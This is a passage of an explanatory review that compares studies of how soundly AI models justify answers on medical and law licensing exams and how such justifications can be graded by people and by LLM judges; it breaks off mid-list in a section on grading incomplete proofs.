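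Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, checked these reasons one option at a time, using the MIR, the exam that doctors in Spain sit to compete for specialist training posts. They tested four models small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B, and MedGemma-27B, which is Gemma with further medical training. (The number before the "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters.) Over eight years of exams, the models got between 62% and 76% of the questions right. The three larger models would have ranked between about 600th and 3,000th in the country, high enough to choose almost any specialty.

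The test of their reasons worked like this:

1. The researchers took 108 questions from older exams. For each, a doctor had published comments on at least two of the options and had chosen the same answer as the official key.
2. The model stated whether each option was the one to mark, gave a one-sentence clinical reason, and then gave its final answer.
3. An LLM judge compared each reason with the doctor's comment on that option. It labelled the reason as the same as the doctor's, different but valid, or wrong. "Wrong" included reasons that were irrelevant, unsupported or too vague, as well as false ones.
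4. The researchers counted the right answers for which the model had rejected at least one option for a wrong reason.

| Model | Right answers with graded reasons | Share with a wrong reason | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% | 27–51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% | 12–29% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% | 9–25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% | 7–24% |

The intervals are wide because each row is based on few answers. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the only statistically significant differences were between Qwen3-8B and the two Gemma models. Medical training had no detectable effect on how often a model gave a wrong reason.

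In one question, an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease develops clubbed fingers, and the most likely cause is lung cancer. MedGemma answered correctly but gave a false reason for rejecting pulmonary fibrosis, that it isn't usually associated with clubbing. Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing. The doctor rejected the other options because they wouldn't produce clubbing so suddenly. A student who learned MedGemma's reason could later dismiss fibrosis in a patient who has it.

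One might expect a model's confidence to reveal such cases. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen option when asked only for the option's number. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. For the three larger models, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time.

Confidence didn't separate right answers with sound reasons from right answers with a wrong reason. The average difference in confidence between the two groups ranged from −0.004 to +0.020, depending on the model. Only Qwen3-14B's difference was distinguishable from zero, and its confidence was higher where a reason was wrong. Average confidence across the exams ran from 0.91 to 0.99, which left little room for a difference. The confidence ratings that the models included with their reasons were no more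 useful. An examiner therefore can't save time by using confidence to decide which justifications to read.

The judge's mistakes also affect these figures. One question asks for the true statement about a patient with severe diabetic kidney disease. One false option states that a high level of protein in the urine is unlikely. Gemma rejected it because a high level is likely, which is also the doctor's reason. The judge labelled Gemma's reason wrong, and made the same mistake for two of the other three models. It can evidently misjudge a model's reason when the model correctly rejects a negatively worded option, and this inflates the rate for every model.

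The method also misses some bad reasons because it grades only the options that a doctor commented on, and the headline measure ignores the reason given for the right option. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower. No physician has checked the judge's labels. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues suggest using existing expert ratings, such as six rheumatologists' ratings of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on MIR questions in *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*.

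### Does requiring a justification change the answer?

Asking an AI system for reasons may also change its answers. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) tested this soon after ChatGPT's release in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*. They entered sample questions from the exam's three stages (Steps 1, 2CK and 3) once as written and once with an instruction to explain why it chose one option and rejected the others. In *Performance of large language models at the MRCS Part A*, Yiu and Lam (2023) used the same design to test Google's Bard and a later version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, on 300 practice questions for a British surgical exam. The Spanish researchers made a similar comparison on their 108 questions.

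| Exam and model | Right without required reasons | Right with required reasons |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE Step 1, ChatGPT | 36.1% | 41.2% |
| USMLE Step 2CK, ChatGPT | 56.9% | 49.5% |
| USMLE Step 3, ChatGPT | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| MRCS, ChatGPT | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| MRCS, Bard | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| MIR, Qwen3-8B | 60% | 56% |
| MIR, Qwen3-14B | 77% | 73% |
| MIR, MedGemma-27B | 71% | 67% |
| MIR, Gemma-3-27B | 77% | 62% |

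ChatGPT improved on two stages of the USMLE and got worse on the third. Each stage had only 102 to 122 questions, so the changes amount to about five to eight questions and may well be noise. These figures count indeterminate responses as incorrect. Excluding those responses raises all the scores but doesn't reverse any of the changes.

The MRCS totals barely changed, but individual answers changed in both directions. In Yiu and Lam's breakdown by topic, ChatGPT lost seven marks across four topics and gained three across two others, so at least ten of its answers switched between right and wrong, although its total fell by only four. At least nine of Bard's answers also switched. The requirement to justify answers didn't necessarily cause all of these switches, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt.

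These chatbots gave reasons even when nobody asked for them, so both studies compared volunteered explanations with required ones. The Spanish comparison is clearer because the researchers read the answer from the start of the model's output when no reasons were required, whereas the model wrote about every option before answering when they were. All four models did worse when they had to give reasons. Chance variation between runs can't explain the changes, because each model always gave the same output for the same prompt. Gemma lost 15 points, so its score in one condition is a poor guide to its score in the other.

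Liévin and colleagues had found something similar with InstructGPT. When the model was asked to reason step by step, its accuracy, averaged over five prompts, stayed at 46% on USMLE questions. It fell from 44.0% to 40.4% on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and from 73.2% to 59.9% on questions about research abstracts.

These results come from older or smaller models not using a special reasoning mode, so they may not apply to the strongest current models. In the Japanese trial, all four models reasoned before answering. Liu and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which prompting a model to reason step by step significantly improved its accuracy.

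Kung and colleagues also checked whether each explanation matched the chosen answer. When ChatGPT had to justify its choice, the explanation matched for 99.1% of right answers and 85.1% of wrong ones. This measure, which they call concordance, is a much weaker standard than soundness because an explanation can match a wrong answer. In the MRCS study, one question asked where to insert a needle to treat air trapped around a lung. Both chatbots chose the second space between the ribs, with and without the requirement to justify. Older trauma guidance recommended that site, but the current edition recommends the fifth space, so a justification based on the old guidance would have matched the answer but been out of date.

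### Why some studies report sound reasoning

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025) gave a more favourable assessment in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*. They gave 100 random MedQA questions to DeepSeek R1, a large model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. It got 93 right, and they describe the reasoning behind those answers as sound. In their fullest example, a pregnant woman has a urinary infection and the model must choose an antibiotic. R1 rejected ampicillin because resistance is common, ceftriaxone because it is broader than necessary, and doxycycline because it is unsafe in pregnancy. It chose nitrofurantoin, which is suitable at her stage of pregnancy. These are the kinds of reasons the Spanish researchers asked for.

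However, Moëll and colleagues concentrated on the seven wrong answers, discussing only a few of the right ones and not marking each one individually. If a clinician had checked all 93 right answers against fixed criteria and found no flaws, the true rate of flawed reasoning among right answers would probably be below about 3%. A general verdict of "sound" can't support such a figure, because a reader without criteria could easily miss a false aside like MedGemma's remark about clubbing. Expert readers also make mistakes. One question required the model to know that the enzyme hexokinase has a low maximum rate, and R1 wrongly called it high. One passage of the error analysis contains the same mistake, describing hexokinase as high-capacity.

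One of the seven wrong answers followed sound reasoning. For a three-week-old baby with green vomit, R1's chain of thought settled on the right option, an abnormality in how the pancreas developed, but R1 gave a different final answer. A doctor who read the chain could have recovered the diagnosis. But sound reasons may still be unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on 150 MedQA questions, the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones.

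The choice of model probably explains part of the difference between these studies. R1 is far larger than the models in the Spanish study, where Qwen's reasoning mode was also switched off. Within that study, the smallest model gave wrong reasons most often. Factors besides accuracy also matter, though. When required to give reasons, Gemma got 62% of answers right and Qwen3-14B 73%, yet Gemma's right answers had no more wrong reasons than Qwen3-14B's.

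The rate of flawed reasons also depends on the type of question. GPT-4V's most common flaws were in describing images, and MedQA questions are text only. The Spanish researchers found that Gemma got 67.8% of image questions right with the correct image, 69.6% with no image and 67.3% with an image from a different question. When the text is enough to answer a question, a model can misdescribe the image and still answer correctly. Excluding image flaws, between 12.4% and 21.3% of GPT-4V's right answers had a flaw in knowledge or reasoning, depending on how much the two kinds overlap. That is close to the 13% to 19% for the three larger models on the MIR, despite the different exams and markers.

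Marking standards differ even more. For *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for 500 difficult questions. Experts then scored twelve models on how fully their explanations covered those steps. Average scores ranged from 0.453 for Med42-70B to 0.759 for MedGemma-27B, which beat larger models including R1 and o3.

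An omitted step lowers the reasoning score even if everything in the explanation is true, and the average includes questions that the model got wrong, so MedGemma's 0.759 doesn't mean that a quarter of its reasoning was false. In one example, a patient develops pneumonia a week into a hospital stay. Llama-3.3-70B recognised a bacterial infection and inferred that the patient had caught it in hospital, but named the wrong bacterium. It scored two out of three for reasoning and nothing for the answer. Marking can be much more lenient without reference steps. An LLM judge that didn't see them gave the same twelve models scores between 0.82 and 0.91.

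A still looser standard is how similar an explanation is to a reference text. Muasher-Kerwin, Hughes and Sanatizadeh (2026) tested GPT-5 on 300 practice questions for physical therapists, occupational therapists and speech-language pathologists in *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* It got between 79% and 91% right, depending on the profession, and its explanations had an average similarity of 0.707 to the official ones. The measure converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. It can give a high score to two statements that differ only by a "not", such as MedGemma's claim about fibrosis and the correct version. Muasher-Kerwin and colleagues warn that similar language doesn't imply equivalent clinical reasoning. A similarity score also can't show how many of GPT-5's 764 correct answers on the Japanese exam had faulty reasons.

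## Law exams, where the reasoning earns the marks

A written law question often has no single right answer, because lawyers disagree about what a statute requires. Examiners can give credit for either side of a disputed point if the candidate argues it well. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected professors' model answers from the University of Zurich for *LEXAM*, a set of law exam questions. Some of these answers have a plus sign beside points that candidates must affirm and a minus sign beside points they must deny. Where a point has both signs, candidates earn the mark by arguing soundly for either side.

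### One case in four steps

*GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) includes a shortened case from the exam that law graduates in Greece must pass to practise. Antonis goes to his dermatologist, Ioannis, to have skin tags removed from his face. Because a bottle is mislabelled, Ioannis's assistant, Penelope, applies pure acetic acid and burns Antonis. He wants €2,500 for plastic surgery and €75,000 for moral damages, and the candidate must decide who is liable.

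The suggested answer is that both are. Law students learn to reach such an answer in four steps:

1. Issue: is Penelope liable for what she did, and is Ioannis liable for something his employee did? A candidate who discusses only Penelope loses every mark that depends on the second question.
2. Rule: under Article 914 of the Civil Code, anyone who unlawfully causes damage must compensate the victim. Article 922 makes employers liable for unlawful damage that employees cause at work.
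3. Application: Penelope applied the acid that burned Antonis, so Article 914 covers her. She was working for Ioannis at the time, so Article 922 covers him. A candidate who quotes both articles and then just asserts liability skips this step.
4. Conclusion: both must compensate Antonis.

An answer-only grader would check only for the word "both". There are four possible answers (Penelope, Ioannis, both or neither), so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. A candidate could also write that both are liable under Article 914, which is the right answer but the wrong rule for Ioannis, because the facts don't show that he handled the acid.

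A candidate could also disagree with the suggested answer and deserve marks. Under that answer, Penelope was negligent, but the bottle was mislabelled and it is unclear by whom. Perhaps an assistant is entitled to trust a label. If so, Ioannis might not be liable under Article 922 either, because it requires unlawful damage by the employee. Antonis would then have to argue that Ioannis was responsible for the label. A Greek court might reject this argument, but the candidate has spotted an issue and applied a rule to the facts, and would get no marks for that if graded against an answer key.

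### What a yes or no leaves out

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, tested 12 systems on German law. One part of the test has 531 short questions that call for a yes or no with reasons. The researchers counted the correct decisions, and an LLM judge also marked each whole response for its result, legal knowledge, application to the facts and clarity. Another part has 581 published exam cases that require a full written solution. Here are three of the models:

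| Model | Correct yes-or-no decisions | Whole response to the same questions (of 100) | Long cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 80.3 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78% | 69.8 | 25% |
| Llama-4 | 77% | 70.1 | 4% |

These models' scores for decisions differ by only two points, which could be chance on 531 questions. GPT-5.4 leads by about ten points when the reasons for the same decisions are marked. The last column comes from different, longer questions, so its scores reflect a harder task as well as different marking. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, is also from OpenAI and might favour the company's models, although it gave even higher scores to models from Anthropic and Google. Across all 12 systems, the yes-or-no scores put the strongest group ahead but understated the differences.

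### Seven professors mark the Japanese bar exam

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (April 2026), Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada had experts mark AI answers to the exam that all judges, prosecutors and attorneys in Japan must pass. Its written part gives candidates long stories, such as one about a disputed sale of mushrooms, and they must find the legal issues themselves.

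Three models answered 21 questions from 2021 to 2023, covering seven compulsory subjects. Each model answered once with the question alone, once with sample questions and answers added, and once with the relevant statutes as well. That produced 189 answers. Seven members of a Japanese law faculty marked them out of 100, with one marker for each subject. The markers used bands based on the official grading policy:

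| Band | Marks | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 75–100 | 0 |
| Good | 58–74 | 10 |
| Adequate | 42–57 | 17 |
| Poor | 0–41 | 162 |

The overall average was 25.6. In the real exam, a score below 25 means immediate failure.

| Model | Question alone | With samples | With samples and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | 16.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22.3 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

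The markers' comments on 104 answers help explain why extra material didn't help more. When models had only the question, markers complained about format, such as answers in bullet fragments, in 10 of 36 comments. Adding the samples reduced this to 2 in 32. Adding the statutes then reduced complaints about missing or incorrect statutes from 11 in 32 to 6 in 36, but complaints about weak application to the facts barely changed, from 10 in 32 to 10 in 36. Giving a model the rule helps it with the second step of a legal argument, stating the rule, much more than with the third, applying it to the facts.

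The models are old (Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024 and o3 from April 2025), so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems would get. The subject averages are also hard to interpret. Depending on the model and the prompt, they ranged from 0.7 to 18.3 in civil law and from 17.0 to 51.3 in constitutional law. The models may be worse at civil law, or its marker may have been stricter, and we can't tell which because each subject had only one marker. The markers also couldn't fully reproduce the official procedure, so Choi and colleagues advise caution in comparing these marks with those of human candidates.

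### Three ways to divide the marks

The Japanese markers gave each answer an overall mark. Other researchers split the mark into parts, which shows more directly where an argument fails.

Greek bar examiners mark out of 10 with no explicit guidelines. Chlapanis and colleagues worked with lawyers to replace this with three scores, each from 1 to 10, and take the average. Facts covers the candidate's grasp of what happened, Cited Articles covers the choice and interpretation of the law, and Analysis covers its application and the conclusion. For each of the 310 questions, the lawyers highlighted the passages of the suggested answer that belong to each part and marked the words that matter most. An LLM judge then compared the models' answers with these passages:

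| Model | Facts | Cited Articles | Analysis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.3 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.71 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.33 |

Cited Articles is the weakest part for every model, but only 0.1 to 0.3 points below Analysis. The gap between facts and law is larger, and it is widest for the weaker models. Gemma scores below the pass mark of 6 on both legal parts, but passes the exam because of its higher score for retelling the facts. An examiner who gave the facts less than a third of the marks would fail it.

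When two licensed lawyers marked five models' answers to the 2024 exam, the best model scored 7.55, below the average human candidate's 7.78. The official committee marked the human candidates, so the comparison is rough. Neither of the top two models in the table was among the five.

German exams suit this approach because students must set out the four steps in order. They state the rule they are going to test, define its terms, fit the facts under each term, and only then conclude. The third of these steps is called *Subsumtion*. Nagl and colleagues divide the mark into ten parts:

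- correctness of the result
- identification of the issues
- legal grounding
- knowledge of doctrine
- *Subsumtion*
- depth on the main problems
- method
- organisation
- terminology
- formal correctness

The ten parts add up to 100 points, which convert to the German scale of 0 to 18. Passing requires a 4, which takes 50 points. Seven of the parts correspond to steps in the argument and carry 90 points in total. The result is only one part, so a candidate can reach the wrong conclusion and still do well.

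On the 581 published cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 58.7 to 61.8 points and passed 76% to 83% of the time. The researchers also wrote 15 new cases and gave them to people, mostly law students with some graduates and a few laypeople, who had two hours for each. The participants averaged 50.0 points unaided and 65.7 when they could use AI systems, while the three top models averaged 66.6 to 69.3 on the same cases.

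The models' errors fell into two main groups. The strongest models tended to write too much, with answers of more than 2,000 words that earned at most half marks for *Subsumtion* and for depth. The Japanese markers had a similar complaint about application in much older models. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often wrote a well-organised argument from the wrong legal rules. A reader without legal training might find this second kind of error hard to spot because the answer looks sound.

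Nagl and colleagues also found right decisions with flawed *Subsumtion* and wrong decisions with sound *Subsumtion*, but they describe both as rare, since the scores for the result and for *Subsumtion* usually rise and fall together. This correlation may overstate the connection, because the same judge gives both scores and could score an argument higher when it agrees with the conclusion.

Brazil's bar exam has an official guide for each question, and Pires and colleagues (2025) used these guides in a benchmark called OAB-Bench. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, each guide contains a model answer with comments and a table that divides the points among the elements of the answer. For the dermatologist, the table might give separate points for naming Article 922 and for noting that Penelope was at work. This is the most specific of the three schemes and the one human candidates face,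 but it costs more to use. Chlapanis and colleagues report that the guides are complex enough to need an expensive judge, at about $50 for each model tested, whereas they spent less than $60 on all their own automated marking. The examiner also has to anticipate candidates' arguments, such as asking who mislabelled the bottle, for the table to include points for them.

### Multiple choice against open questions

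Fan and colleagues turned 340 exams from 116 courses into 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice ones. Each multiple-choice question lists two to five legal statements, and each option names a set of them as correct. Three LLM judges scored each open answer against the professor's, and the lowest score counted.

| Model | Open questions (of 100) | Multiple choice, four options |
|---|---|---|
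| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.3 | 29.9% |
| Phi-4 | 38.5 | 40.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.1 | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 24.0% |

The same models do well or badly on both multiple-choice and open questions, but the ranking of the models in the middle differs. Phi-4 is almost 11 points ahead of Gemma on multiple choice and almost 3 points behind on open questions, and neither difference is likely to be chance. This reversal may be due to something other than legal reasoning. About 83% of the open test questions are in German, compared with 63% of the multiple-choice ones, and Fan and colleagues suggest that Gemma benefits from its developers' focus on many languages. The mix of subjects also differs between the two formats.

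The gap between open and multiple-choice questions is hard to measure because the two are scored differently. Fan and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with open questions, yet GPT-5 scores 7.5 points higher on them. The open-question score is roughly the share of the professor's answer that the model reproduced, with partial credit. The multiple-choice score is the share of questions it got right, and guessing alone would give 25%. The standard correction for guessing lowers GPT-5's multiple-choice score from 62.7% to 50%. A proper comparison would need the same questions in both formats, like the paired marking of mathematical answers and proofs in the Open Proof Corpus.

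In a second, more informative experiment, Fan and colleagues took 385 questions with five statements each and varied only the number of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.6% right with four options and 35.6% with 32. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations, so 32 options cover every combination and the model has to judge every statement correctly. If it judged them independently and equally well, a score of 35.6% would mean it was right about each statement 81% of the time. With only four options, judging one statement correctly rules out about half of the wrong options on average, so a model can do well with partial knowledge.

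DeepSeek-V3 came third of the seven models in this experiment with four options, last with 32, and sixth on the open questions. Overall, the 32-option ranking is close to the open-question ranking, with only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped. Some of the movement is noise, because several models were within about a point of each other with four options. Still, an examiner who lacks the resources to mark essays would do better to make wrong answers harder to eliminate than to keep the usual four options.

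### Real citations and relevant ones

Legal justifications cite their sources, which makes part of them easy to check. Choi and colleagues had a law school graduate check every law and precedent (an earlier court decision) cited in the 189 Japanese answers. A citation counted as false if the law or decision didn't exist as named, or if a quotation contradicted the original. Of the 2,575 references to laws, 381 (14.8%) were false, as were 295 of the 441 references to precedents (66.9%).

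The rate of false citations is a poor guide to the quality of an argument. GPT-4o made six or seven citations per answer and had the lowest rate of false ones, about 11%, but it also had the lowest marks. o3 made about 29 per answer and 30% of them were false, yet its marks were much higher. A system can avoid false citations by citing very little, so examiners also need to reward relevant citations.

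Providing the relevant statutes along with the question lowered the false rate for all three models. Claude's fell from 14.6% to 5.1%, but o3's was still 22.8%. Choi and colleagues cite a finding that commercial legal research tools that search a database before answering also gave false or unsupported material 17% to 33% of the time.

A real citation can fail to support the claim it is attached to. In an example from Fan and colleagues, A and B, who live in Switzerland, have a contract with C, who lives in France. A clause in the contract sends disputes to "arbitration in Switzerland" or to French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A, and the question is whether the Swiss Private International Law Act determines if the clause is valid. The professor answers no, relying on Article 176 and on the Swiss Federal Tribunal's view that only the parties to the proceedings count, since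 A and B both live in Switzerland. The professor also notes that this view is disputed.

The language model answered yes and cited Article 193. That article deals with awards that arbitrators have already made, not with whether an agreement to arbitrate is valid. But the article exists, so a program that compares citations with the statute book would accept it. The Japanese checker would also have passed it, because it counted an article number alone as correct if the article was real. Only someone who knows the law, or who reads the article and thinks about it, would see that it doesn't support the answer.

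The Greek results suggest that choosing the right article is difficult in itself. Candidates there can bring the legal codes into the exam, so Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models whole chapters that contained every article they needed and many they didn't. The models still did worst on Cited Articles.

### Disagreement between markers

An obvious objection is that legal experts disagree about what mark an essay deserves. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. On the scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Only 42% of marks were within one point of the answer's mean. With a pass mark of 4, some candidates would pass or fail depending on who read their work. Nagl and colleagues had three people mark each of 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them,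 and found an average gap of 5.2 points. In Zurich, three legal experts who scored 50 answers from 0 to 10 differed by about 2 points on average.

Disagreement between graders is a serious problem when marking a single answer. If Hufeld's marks followed a normal curve, a range of 6.47 among 23 graders would imply that a typical mark is about 1.7 points from the mean. Averaging three graders' marks would reduce that to about 1 point but triple the cost. Disagreement affects comparisons between systems less, because errors in both directions largely cancel over hundreds of answers. In the German trial, the average of the three reviewers' marks had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 would mean that all the variation came from the solutions rather than the markers.

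Consistent strictness doesn't cancel out in this way. The single civil-law marker in the Japanese study may have given every model 10 points too few. Correcting for this would not change the models' ranking within civil law and would raise the overall average by only about 1.4 points, but civil law would no longer be their worst subject. If all seven markers had been that strict, the corrected average would be 35.6 instead of 25.6. Using several markers per subject would fix this, as would mixing in answers by human candidates whose official marks are known.

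Some of the disagreement also reflects the law itself, since two competent lawyers can differ about how convincing an argument is. Fan and colleagues told their human experts not to penalise extra points that were legally sound, but told the LLM judges to penalise most departures from the professor's answer unless certain that they were correct and relevant. The instruction to the LLM judges probably makes marks more consistent, partly by penalising candidates who find a good argument that the professor left out.

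## Automated grading of justifications

Seven professors could mark 189 answers to the Japanese bar exam, but the German and Swiss law benchmarks produced thousands of answers each, so their creators used LLM judges. Examiners who want to mark reasons on that scale can choose between four main methods, which need different amounts of preparation:

| Method | What someone must supply for each question |
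|---|---|
| Text similarity | A reference explanation |
| Step-by-step error detection | Usually nothing beyond the question or source text |
| LLM judge with a general prompt | Nothing |
| LLM judge with a reference and rubric | A correct solution and a list of criteria with marks |

### Text similarity

ROUGE and BLEU score a justification by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can also raise the score. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but in law they barely correlate with quality. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE and 0.07 with BERTScore. In another study, the model with the highest ROUGE score on case-law analyses also had the highest rate of unsupported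 citations.

A candidate can raise a similarity score by copying phrases from the reference, and will lose marks for a valid argument that is worded differently. The program that scored entailment trees compared facts and steps, but it also marked down valid arguments that differed from the reference.

### Looking for a faulty step

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva et al., 2022) scores individual steps. It compares each step with the question to look for irrelevant or repetitive steps, uses a model trained on entailment to look for steps that contradict the question or each other, and scores grammar and fluency. Most of these measures need no reference explanation. But they can miss a false step that stays on topic and contradicts nothing else in the text. For example, a grader needs medical knowledge to reject MedGemma's claim that pulmonary fibrosis isn't usually associated with clubbed fingers.

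Process reward models, a later approach, are trained to score each step of a solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two of them indirectly in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* Four language models each graded every proof 16 times, and a process reward model chose which of the 16 gradings to keep. Each process reward model's choices agreed with experts better than a simple majority vote did for only one of the four graders. Both process reward models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

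Other researchers have language models check the steps, as in the inequality benchmark, which used a separate judge for each kind of flaw. In law, a method called LeMAJ splits an answer into individual statements and checks each against the source documents. According to Nagl, its correctness scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.26 on its creators' data and 0.70 on a public dataset. The correlation was only 0.02 to 0.08 for a judge that scored the whole answer with a general prompt. But Nagl points out that splitting up an answer only organises the checking. Someone still has to decide what a good answer must contain and how many marks each part is worth.

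### Comparing a grader with people

To validate a grader, researchers have experts mark a sample of answers independently, run the grader on the same sample, and measure how well the two sets of marks agree. Suppose a human and a machine each pass 20 of 100 proofs, and both pass the same 12:

| | Machine passes | Machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 12 | 8 |
| Human fails | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 84 proofs. But two markers who each passed 20% of proofs at random would also agree often. Both would pass a proof 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would fail it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the markers cover:

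κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A machine that failed every proof would agree with the human 80% of the time and get a kappa of 0.

Even with a kappa of 0.5, the human failed 8 of the 20 proofs that the machine passed. If the human is right, someone who relies on the machine's passes will accept a bad proof 40% of the time.

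Kappa also depends on how common passes are. With the same 84% agreement, it would be 0.68 if each marker passed half the proofs, but only 0.11 if each passed a tenth. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of one small model's answers and 82.9% of a larger model's, yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656). Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were right, so physicians who marked most of them wrong would often have agreed by chance.

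When marks run from 0 to 7, researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement between graders. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. A plain correlation misses some errors. As Nagl points out, a grader can give every answer three points too many and still correlate perfectly with human marks.

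A fair comparison between LLM and human graders also has to measure both against the same standard, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one colleague. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians mark language models' answers to fill-in-the-blank questions from German medical students' flashcards. On the 200 questions that all ten marked, Gemini 3 Flash, the best of nine LLM graders, had a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' majority verdict. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612, but when the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average was 0.709, slightly above Gemini's.

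Checking whether LLM judges agree with each other or with themselves does not establish that their grades are correct. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured how often ten models confirmed that their own earlier output had the property they were asked to give it. The more consistent models reproduced more of the clinical errors that physicians had identified in a separate dataset.

### References and rubrics for proofs

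Ma and colleagues used ProofBench, their dataset of 435 marked proofs, to find out what an LLM needs to judge proofs. The proofs cover 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. Five experts then marked the proofs out of seven, using the schemes as a guide but also giving credit for other valid methods.

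One problem from the 2025 USAMO asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Its scheme divides the marks like this:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and distinct

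A proof that stops after the second part gets at most 3 points. A flawed argument in the last part limits the total to 5, and a small gap takes off one point. A candidate who only tries examples gets no points.

Ma and colleagues then gave LLM judges different materials and measured how far their marks were from the experts' marks. These are the average errors, in points out of seven:

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
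|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. Once a judge had the scheme, adding the reference solution improved only o3's grading, and that gain was within the margin of error. The choice of model mattered most, since GPT-4o with its best materials was less accurate than o3 with none.

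The scheme helps partly because the experts used it too. When o3 got a newly generated scheme instead, its marks were further from the experts' marks. An examiner who writes the scheme and gives it to the judge can expect the full benefit, unlike an outsider who has to guess the examiner's scheme.

Instructions had a smaller effect. The judge o3 did best when told it could give equivalent credit for other methods. Gemini and o4-mini were more accurate when told to follow the scheme strictly, but strict marking risks denying credit to candidates whose proofs are valid but unexpected.

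With both materials, o3 was within one point of the experts' mark 76.5% of the time. When two experts marked the same proof, they were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The comparison is rough and may make o3 look better than it is, because the experts had settled their disagreements before the researchers compared o3's marks with theirs.

### Several passes

Running the same judge repeatedly helps a little. In Ma and colleagues' test, one run of o3 had an average error of 0.98 points, and taking the median of five runs reduced this to 0.93. They call the five-run version ProofGrader.

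Splitting grading into stages gave mixed results. In one version, the judge listed the errors and decided whether the proof was correct before giving a mark. This reduced o4-mini's average error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking a judge to criticise its own marking and then give a final verdict barely helped.

ProofGrader did well at a more practical task, picking the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked them all. The proofs ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.62 for the best proof for each problem. A judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect picked proofs averaging 2.48, because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label. The ability to rank proofs matters if developers use the grades as rewards in training.

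### Where partial credit goes wrong

Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, looked more closely at incomplete proofs. They marked 90 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlists, and added 385 solutions by various models that human judges had marked for MathArena. The same Gemini model then acted as the grader. In the full version, it worked through five steps:

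1. Group the known solutions to the problem by method.
2. Find the group closest to the candidate's solution.
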